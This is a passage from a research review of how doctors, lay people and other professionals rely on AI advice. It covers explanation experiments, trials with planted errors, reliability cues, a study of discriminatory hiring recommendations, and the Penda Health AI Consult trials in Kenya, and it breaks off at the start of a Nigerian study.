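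Contradictions in the explanations also helped people reject wrong answers. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one. For example, the explanation for the wrong answer about Brazil gave the country's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, making Brazil's share roughly half. People followed 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. Even so, several participants said they had done the arithmetic and rejected the answer because of it.

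As with warnings, the best format depends on how often the AI is right. In this experiment, sources alone led to the highest overall accuracy, at about 53%. If people responded the same way to an LLM that was right 90% of the time, sources alone would lead to about 69% accuracy, and sources with an explanation to about 74%.

### When checking is easier than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people who accept explained advice without much thought may be making a sensible choice about effort, rather than showing a bias towards anything that sounds reasonable. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people have little reason to check.

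They think this was the case in many earlier experiments. Someone who reads a long justification for an answer to a reading-comprehension question may as well read the passage. An explanation that breaks a meal down into ingredients still leaves the user to estimate the calories in each one.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies, in which a total of 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Mazes suit the test because following a marked route is much easier than finding one, and the difference grows with the size of the maze. On easy mazes, explanations did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. On harder ones, people who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. The reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to understand.

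People also relied less on wrong answers when the researchers offered more money for correct ones. In the last study, people valued explanations more when the maze was hard and the explanation was simple. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that explanations always increase over-reliance. They also suggest that Haag's average may be so small because it mostly reflects tasks in which the explanations saved people little work.

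A maze is an unusually favourable case, however, because anyone can see when a route runs through a wall. A wrong diagnosis can come with reasons that are all true. The patient in Khanna and colleagues' example may really have abdominal pain and a high white blood cell count, but a student who confirmed both would still not know whether another disease explained them better.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

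Doctors with more experience may be able to make that judgement. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) studied 101 US radiologists with nearly 14 years of medical experience on average. Each radiologist saw 20 real cases, with a short description and at least one scan per case. One group worked without AI, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. The plain format gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the second listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the third gave a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

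Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the plain format (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues concluded that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise and correct the LLM's errors.

Their reliance data only partly support this conclusion. The table shows how often radiologists followed correct diagnoses that had sound explanations and wrong diagnoses that had faulty ones.

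| Format of the advice | Followed correct diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning rejected far more wrong advice than those who saw a list of five options. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list seems complete, so doctors stop looking for other options. But radiologists who saw only the diagnosis rejected wrong advice as often as those who saw the reasoning. Part of the step-by-step format's advantage over the plain diagnosis probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not.

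The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. It was no longer significant when they looked only at cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, but this excluded many of the cases in which the format could have mattered most. When the step-by-step reasoning behind a correct diagnosis was faulty, radiologists still followed the diagnosis 94% of the time, so they may have been judging the diagnosis more than the reasoning.

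Unlike the medical students, these radiologists did not follow wrong advice more often when it came with a fuller explanation. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that detailed explanations can be safe for experienced doctors than that they help those doctors catch errors.

### How expertise affects who is misled

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested several types of explanation on lay people and doctors. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 of them. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or reasons written by an LLM.

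| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written reasons | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Written reasons had the largest effect in both directions, though the overall differences between the types of explanation were not significant. If these effects held at other levels of AI accuracy, written reasons would lead to more correct answers than the prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. That calculation treats all mistakes equally, but a missed melanoma is far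 more serious than an unnecessary visit to a doctor.

The LLM rarely invented signs of disease. More often, it cited real criteria that the photograph met only partly or unclearly. In one case, the AI had mistaken an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the written reasons included a mismatch between the mole's two halves. A lay person could see that this was more or less true, but would have needed to know how lopsided a harmless mole can be in order to reject the advice.

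In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. Without AI, their first choice was correct 11.5% of the time, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy, whichever type of explanation came with it. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, Xu says experts can test an explanation against what they already know. For less experienced users, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

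The doctors' resilience is less impressive than it appears. They were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall and this measure could not have detected much harm. Doctors and lay people are also hard to compare because the two experiments used different tasks. Better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task as the doctors. The students deferred to the AI more than the doctors did, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and people who knew more about skin disease deferred less.

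Written reasons also helped the doctors least. They raised the accuracy of first choices by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 points for the prediction alone, although this difference could be due to chance. However, doctors who saw written reasons were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. A doctor who knows which diagnoses are doubtful can order a test or ask a colleague, but the experiment did not offer those options.

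Expertise did not always protect doctors from depending on the AI. When they saw its advice and written reasons before giving their own diagnosis, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points. But the order did not significantly change their final accuracy.

Lay people who misjudged both photographs that the AI got wrong had been 65.8% accurate before they saw any advice, compared with 72.5% for other lay people. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be led astray. The figures somewhat overstate this link, because less skilled people are more likely to misjudge two difficult photographs even if they ignore the AI.

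### Whether the user can check the explanation

The results of these experiments fit best with the idea that explanations help when users can check them. A checkable explanation must contain something that would look wrong if the recommendation were wrong, and the user must be able to notice it with less effort than making the decision alone. A route through a maze meets both requirements for almost anyone, as do two population figures that contradict the answer they accompany. A remark that a mole is lopsided may meet them for a dermatologist but not for a patient. Users can still find an explanation convincing when they can't check it, and they then accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong.

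Under this account, the same explanation can make one person more selective and another more credulous, which a ranking of explanation types can't predict. The account also fits the small average effect in Haag's analysis. But only the maze experiments deliberately varied how hard explanations were to check. Expertise may instead protect people simply because experts have firmer opinions and change them less. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study rejected most wrong diagnoses even when they had almost no explanation to examine.

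People also may not check an AI's output even when they can. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' study never opened the accurate sources that were one click away. An explanation may need to show the user the decisive evidence directly, such as the sentence in a drug reference that rules out a prescription.

An organisation can test whether its own staff can check an AI's explanations. It can give them a set of past cases that includes some of the AI's mistakes, show the explanations to a randomly chosen half of the staff, and count how many right and wrong recommendations each group accepts. If the staff with explanations accept more of both, the explanations are persuading them without helping them tell good advice from bad. The law might still require the organisation to provide explanations, but it should not rely on them to catch the AI's mistakes.

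## Experiments with professionals: what experts do when the AI is wrong

Experiments have had mixed results on whether expertise protects professionals from wrong AI advice. Professionals should be better than laypeople at noticing it, because they know more about the cases and may have learned what mistakes AI makes. In Xu and colleagues' skin-disease experiment, wrong advice hardly affected the doctors' accuracy, and Columbia DBMI called their expertise a "firewall". In other experiments, experienced specialists and doctors with training in AI accepted many wrong recommendations.

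### Doctors trained to use AI

Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as the usual reference sources. Half of the doctors received ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

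Reviewers scored the diagnoses, reasoning and proposed next steps without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice contained the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

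These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. The doctors were free to ignore ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it. The errors could not have misled doctors who never looked at the advice, so they probably had an even larger effect on those who did.

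The trial shows that a 20-hour course does not make doctors immune to bad advice. The course may still have helped, since every participant had taken it and untrained doctors might have been affected more. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't establish whether the doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. Some of the gap between the groups could come from these doctors missing out on good advice in three cases.

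### Whether it matters that the advice comes from AI

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source can lower doctors' performance, so the effect need not be specific to automation. A colleague's mistaken note in the patient's file might have had the same effect. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give doctors the same wrong advice and vary only its apparent source.

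*Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes a similar, earlier experiment in which radiologists and doctors in internal and emergency medicine looked at chest X-rays and received a right or wrong diagnosis. The researchers said the diagnosis came from either an AI or a radiologist. Wrong advice made the doctors less accurate in both cases, as Zwaan and colleagues would expect.

In a more recent trial, internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists (*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds*, 2026). They also adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they thought it came from. However, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in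 medicine* and found two in which people accepted advice more often when they thought it came from a human.

Equal adoption rates do not show that doctors used the advice well, because they may have accepted whatever they were given.

The evidence therefore supports Zwaan and colleagues' explanation of the effect, but that explanation does not make the effect smaller. An AI system with a systematic fault may also give the same bad advice to every doctor who uses it, whereas a colleague's mistaken note usually affects one patient. If doctors are too ready to accept advice in general, teaching them about AI may be less useful than giving them a way to tell which recommendations are doubtful.

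### A reliability signal for each case

Qazi and colleagues tested this approach in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). Seventy-two doctors with AI training each assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations if they wished. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors, this time for all the doctors.

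The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, to give the doctors a realistic idea of how often it is right. The second was a numerical accuracy rating for each recommendation, averaged from assessments by three LLMs from different families and shown with a red, amber or green traffic light. Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

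The interval is wide, so the gain could be trivial or substantial. The trial also tested both cues together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The case-by-case rating seems more likely to have helped, because an overall accuracy figure gives a doctor no reason to doubt one recommendation more than another.

The rating may work less well on errors that arise naturally. The researchers had altered ChatGPT's advice, so the other LLMs were checking mistakes that ChatGPT had not made itself. When an LLM goes wrong because a case is hard or its training material is misleading, other LLMs may well make the same mistake and give it a green light. Doctors who had learned to rely on the light might then be less careful than if they had never seen it. A hospital could test the rating on real past errors before showing it to staff.

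### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors might also discover an AI's mistakes from what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 doctors in two online experiments. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

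The AI's classification was wrong because the drug had the same effect on both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

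| Experiment | AI's classification | Patients given the drug | Doctors' average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Drug works | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug is useless | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug is useless | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, 30 patients were classified as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. The average doctor treated about ten fewer patients in the less sensitive group. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, this meant about five fewer recoveries. The doctors' average rating of the drug's effectiveness for the less sensitive group was almost exactly right, but they did not realise that it worked no better for the highly sensitive group.

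The second experiment shows how a belief can survive contrary evidence. The average doctor gave the useless drug to about 23 of the 30 highly sensitive patients, and about 16 of those treated would have recovered. The doctor had to compare them with the six or seven untreated patients, most of whom also recovered, to see that the drug had done nothing. A doctor who mainly noticed the recoveries after treatment would think the drug worked. Doctors who gave the drug to more patients tended to rate it as more effective, which is consistent with this explanation.

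These doctors got immediate feedback, which Berger and colleagues' review suggested might help people work with AI. But the feedback showed whether a patient recovered, and the doctors had to work out for themselves what this implied about the AI. A hospital that wants its staff to learn when a system is unreliable may need to compare patients' outcomes on their behalf.

The doctors had little reason to doubt the AI at the start. Vinas and colleagues did not say whether anyone had validated it, and doctors normally work with classifications that others have tested. The experiments also did not include a group that received the same labels from a human. In an earlier study by the same researchers, lay internet users followed wrong labels in much the same way, although they had not been explicitly told that the labels came from an AI. This again suggests that the problem is not limited to trust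 in machines.

In the first experiment, the doctors' trust in the AI explained little of their behaviour. They rated its reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, but those who rated it higher were not significantly more likely to follow its classification. Their general attitudes to AI made no significant difference either. By contrast, Jackson and colleagues concluded that attitudes held before an experiment guided whether people accepted AI advice in 10 of the 11 studies that examined them. Some of those studies inferred attitudes from whether doctors accepted less advice from an AI than from a human, which makes the link partly circular. None of the 11 tested whether attitudes affected the accuracy of decisions.

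### How far experience protects

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists with different levels of experience. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

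| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced group was more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced group, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. A hospital that tested only on cases the tool got right would see almost no difference between its junior and senior staff.

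Two of the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed also found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. But experts sometimes accept less advice overall, whether right or wrong. Of the ten studies that compared acceptance by expertise, five found that experts agreed with the AI less often and five found no clear relationship. Experts may therefore avoid some of the AI's mistakes but also ignore some of its corrections.

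How much professionals lose by resisting good advice depends on how accurate they are without it. Suppose a specialist gets 90 of 100 cases right and a trainee gets 60. Good advice could correct at most ten of the specialist's decisions but up to 40 of the trainee's. Wrong advice also puts more of the specialist's right answers at risk, so it makes sense for the specialist to be harder to persuade. Jackson and colleagues suggest that trust is roughly appropriate across groups of doctors, because those with less to gain from AI tend to trust it less. Within each group, however, individual doctors often could not tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

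By this reasoning, AI should help non-experts more, and six studies in the review found that it did. Two found that it helped experts more, and nine found about the same benefit for both. The studies covered different tasks and defined expertise in different ways, from years of practice to specialist training, so someone with 20 years in general practice might count as an expert in one study and a novice in another. Employers therefore can't safely use seniority to decide who should have access to a tool.

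### When professionals give the AI too little weight

Professionals can also do badly by sticking to their own opinions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history made their assessments more accurate, but on average the AI's predictions did not.

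The radiologists gave their answers as probabilities, so Agarwal and colleagues could compare them with the results of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI then flags the scan, which is eight times as likely for a patient with pneumonia as for one without. If the AI's evidence is separate from the radiologist's, the odds should become 8 to 4, a chance of 67%. A radiologist who gave the flag half its proper weight would multiply the odds by the square root of eight, about 2.8, and arrive at 41%, which might be too low to start treatment.

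Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. The radiologists also treated the predictions and their own judgement as separate evidence when the two overlapped, a mistake that Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could overcome these mistakes, it would usually be best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, not both.

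The trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored doctors who had access to it may be another example of too little reliance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that those doctors averaged 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 seconds for doctors without GPT-4. This difference could be due to chance, so the trial doesn't clearly show that access to GPT-4 saved time either.

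These results are compatible with the trials with planted errors, because which mistake does more harm depends on how often the AI is right. The same doctor could make both mistakes in one day, accepting a wrong diagnosis from the AI in an unfamiliar case and dismissing a correct one in a case that seemed routine.

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) looked for both mistakes in four earlier medical studies, with a total of 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. They distinguished agreement with an AI from its influence, which is its ability to change the user's mind or confidence. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's influence varied considerably.

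The AI influenced decisions about X-rays the most. Campagner and colleagues found that clinicians reading MRI scans had a strong tendency to keep their first answer. Their measure compares the odds that clinicians kept a wrong answer despite correct advice with the odds that they accepted the correction. A value of 1 would mean the two were equally common, and the value for MRI was 6.94.

Campagner and colleagues recommend adapting AI systems to their users. For example, a trainee who accepts almost everything might need to give an answer before seeing the AI's. A specialist who never changes an answer might need stronger evidence that the AI is right. But the four studies used different kinds of image or recording, so it is unclear whether the clinicians, the scans or the AI caused the MRI result. An organisation would have to measure how its own staff respond to the AI before choosing a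 remedy.

### Hiring and lending

Most of this research is about medicine, where there is usually a right diagnosis. Recruiters and loan officers often choose between several acceptable applicants, and a bad recommendation may be unfair without being obviously wrong. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminated by gender. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI designed to be fair or one that discriminated.

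The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Their choices were less biased with the fair AI, although their own prejudices still influenced those choices. Human oversight therefore did not prevent discrimination, and the choice of AI mattered more than having a person check it.

Expertise may offer little protection here because each recommendation can look reasonable on its own. If an AI prefers a man to an equally qualified woman, a recruiter who sees only those two candidates has no evidence of a pattern. The pattern appears only across many decisions, as with the drug in Vinas and colleagues' experiments. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so some may not have seen it as their job to correct the AI. They also needed guidance about when to override it. A firm could provide this guidance.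 It could also audit the recommendations in bulk, which would be more likely to reveal discrimination than asking each recruiter to watch for it.

### Planted errors and real ones

Experiments can show how professionals respond to a wrong recommendation, but they are much less informative about how often wrong recommendations cause harm. Errors affected half of the cases in the flawed set in Qazi and colleagues' first trial and 12 of the last 40 mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. Organisations would hopefully reject a tool that was wrong so often. If errors lowered doctors' scores by 28 points in each affected case but occurred in only one case in 20, the average loss across all cases would be 1.4 points, although the loss for each affected patient would be just as large.

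People may also be less likely to catch errors when errors are rare. Students in Skitka's flight simulation, for example, missed many of the events that a mostly reliable aid failed to flag. A doctor who spots a mistake in the second case of an experiment has good reason to look for more, unlike one who has seen a tool perform well for months. Experiments with many planted errors may therefore overstate how often bad advice does harm but understate how likely professionals are to miss it.

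Planted errors may also differ in kind from real ones. Researchers choose clinically important mistakes that have a clear right answer, so that they can score the responses. Real mistakes may be concentrated in ambiguous cases, where the doctor is also likely to be wrong.

It is hard to predict how people would behave if a patient were at risk. Participants might take less care because nobody can come to harm, or more care because researchers are scoring them. In a clinic, they could also order another test, ask a colleague or see the patient again the next day. Sivaraman and colleagues likewise measured only simulated health outcomes in their sepsis study. Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying their own results to real decisions because their task was simple.

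Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, only two took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled. Only one measured how decisions changed over time. People usually adjust their trust in a tool as they gain experience with it, so a single-session study may exaggerate a problem that would fade or miss one that would develop later.

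*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies give doctors a fixed written case or a structured task, whereas in a consultation the doctor is still gathering information when the AI makes its suggestion. A wrong suggestion might then change which questions the doctor asks, and the doctor might never ask the one that would have exposed the mistake.

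## Field trials in clinics: do recommendations change care and outcomes?

Field trials test AI advice with real patients, so researchers can check whether the patients get better. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and are not doctors, see most patients and decide on treatment themselves. Since 2024, Penda has given them an LLM-based tool called AI Consult, which comments on their notes during the visit.

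### A button that clinicians had to press

The first version gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) used Penda's computer logs to show that use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months in 2024. In interviews, some staff said they had at first doubted the tool or feared it would replace them. Their confidence grew with training, support from colleagues and improvements to the tool. But nobody had measured their trust beforehand, so it is unclear whether confidence increased use or resulted from it.

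Some clinicians opened the tool only for difficult cases. Obong'o and colleagues suspected that overconfidence kept clinicians from asking for help they needed. Those who used the tool seemed to like it. They rated 31% of its responses, and 99.5% of these ratings were thumbs up.

Clinicians often liked the advice without acting on it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits in which a clinician had asked for the tool's most detailed feedback. The clinician left the notes unchanged in 62% of these visits.

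The reviewers found a safety concern in 547 of the original notes, and the AI's advice led clinicians to remove or reduce the risk in 118 of these (22%). The AI also gave harmful advice in 115 visits, and the final notes for 67 of these visits (58%) included at least part of it. Agweyu and colleagues concluded that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice.

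That comparison may exaggerate the problem. The researchers re-examined the most serious cases and found that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. A clinician who kept that treatment would appear to have followed the AI, even though the AI had not changed the decision.

### How the traffic light works

In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with a version that runs in the background. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. Whenever the clinician finishes a key part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the LLM GPT-4o reads what the clinician has written so far and returns one of three colours:

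- Green means that the AI has no concerns.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a serious concern. It appears as a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

Yellow and red alerts come with a reason and a suggested action, but the clinician still decides what to do. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri recalls a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Njeri thought he had a cold until a yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate. Njeri listened to his heart, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

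The timing of an alert affects whether clinicians can use it. Penda first considered checking the record only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Penda also had to limit the number of red alerts, because clinicians may start to ignore a tool that interrupts them too often.

Staff who would never have pressed the button now saw the red alerts anyway, although they could still reject the advice.

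### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda gave the new version to about half of its clinicians. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics to clinicians with and without the tool, and independent physicians reviewed records for diagnostic and treatment errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented about one diagnostic error per 18 visits and one treatment error per 14.

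These gains took effort from Penda. The difference between the groups grew after Penda began a campaign to help clinicians understand the tool and encourage them to use it. Penda had also been improving the tool before then, so the campaign may not explain all of the increase.

Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Korom and colleagues took this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned what to write in their notes to avoid an alert.

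The study's main weakness is that the physicians judged care from the written record. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, which can make the same care look better. History-taking errors fell the most, by 32%, but some of these errors may have been failures to write down the patient's answer. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. All but one of the authors worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

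### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI Consult helped patients. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. It was cluster-randomised, with all of a clinical officer's patients assigned to the same group. Each of the 103 officers worked either with AI Consult or without it throughout the trial. If officers had switched, they could have applied what they learned from the AI to patients in the comparison group.

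The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers called the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported problems without knowing which patients' clinicians had used AI.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failures were rare, this corresponds to a risk about 23% lower with the AI, or roughly five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the trial did not establish any benefit.

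The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Physicians reviewed notes from 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the AI group's diagnoses, treatment plans and completeness. The reviewers did not know which clinicians had used AI, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. But the tool made no clear difference to several more specific measures of care, including whether patients with a fever received the right antibiotic treatment and whether clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure or child malnutrition. Patients in the two groups were equally satisfied.

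### Why the raw and adjusted figures point in different directions

The AI group looks slightly worse in the raw percentages but better in the adjusted odds ratio. This can happen when the AI group has a larger share of its patients at clinics where treatment often fails. In the invented example below, AI reduces failures by a quarter at both clinics, yet the AI group has more failures overall.

| Clinic | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
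|---|---|---|
| A, where failures are common | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| B, where failures are rare | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The AI group does worse in total because most of its patients went to clinic A. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

The split of patients between the two groups also varied between clinics in the Penda trial. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the comparison group, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but this imbalance is a likely cause, perhaps together with differences between individual officers. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, which fits this explanation. However, the statistical model pulls the clinics' estimates towards one another, so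 they are not 14 independent pieces of evidence of a benefit.

The adjusted result is the better guide, but either figure alone could easily mislead readers. The University of Birmingham reported the raw percentages, while NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant.

### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

Agweyu and colleagues also had the expert panel review 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and the rest as neutral. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

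The experts judged only whether the clinicians' decisions to follow or not follow the advice were clinically justified, and they considered 71.6% of them unjustified. The paper gives no criteria for "justified", but its diagram of the results shows how the judgements were distributed.

| Clinician's response to the alert | Alerts | Experts called it justified | Experts called it unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
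| Followed fully | 195 | 180 (92%) | 15 (8%) |
| Followed partly | 573 | 86 (15%) | 487 (85%) |
| Did not follow | 232 | 18 (8%) | 214 (92%) |

The experts almost always approved when clinicians followed the AI's advice fully and usually disapproved when they followed it only partly or not at all. About two-thirds of the decisions the experts judged unjustified came from clinicians who had followed part of the advice. If the experts were right, the main problem in these clinics was under-reliance, whereas vignette trials with planted errors mostly reveal over-reliance.

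The experts may have judged the clinicians too harshly. Advice can be safe and appropriate without being necessary, so a clinician who followed two suggestions out of three may have had a good reason to leave out the third. The clinicians had also examined the patients, and may have known that a patient had already tried a drug or could not pay for a test.

Red alerts also provide only part of the evidence needed to judge reliance. The AI issues them when it flags a possible problem in the record, so the share that clinicians follow is similar to relative AI reliance, which is how often people accept the AI's corrections. Red alerts don't show how often the AI gave a green light to a mistake, or whether clinicians then noticed it themselves.

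### Satisfied health workers in Nigeria

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had a physician examine the same patients as the health workers, to address the problem of judging care from notes. The study covered 660 patients and 21 community health workers at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers there have three years of training and often treat patients in places without a doctor. According to an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, the LLM was a September 2024 version of OpenAI's o1-mini.

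Each health worker saw a patient, wrote a plan, received comments from the LLM and revised the plan. A physician at the clinic then examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment. Later, the physician rated the health worker's original and revised plans against the patient's needs, without being told which plan was which. Because of an early software error, some physicians always saw the original plan first, so the researchers used only the ratings for later patients.

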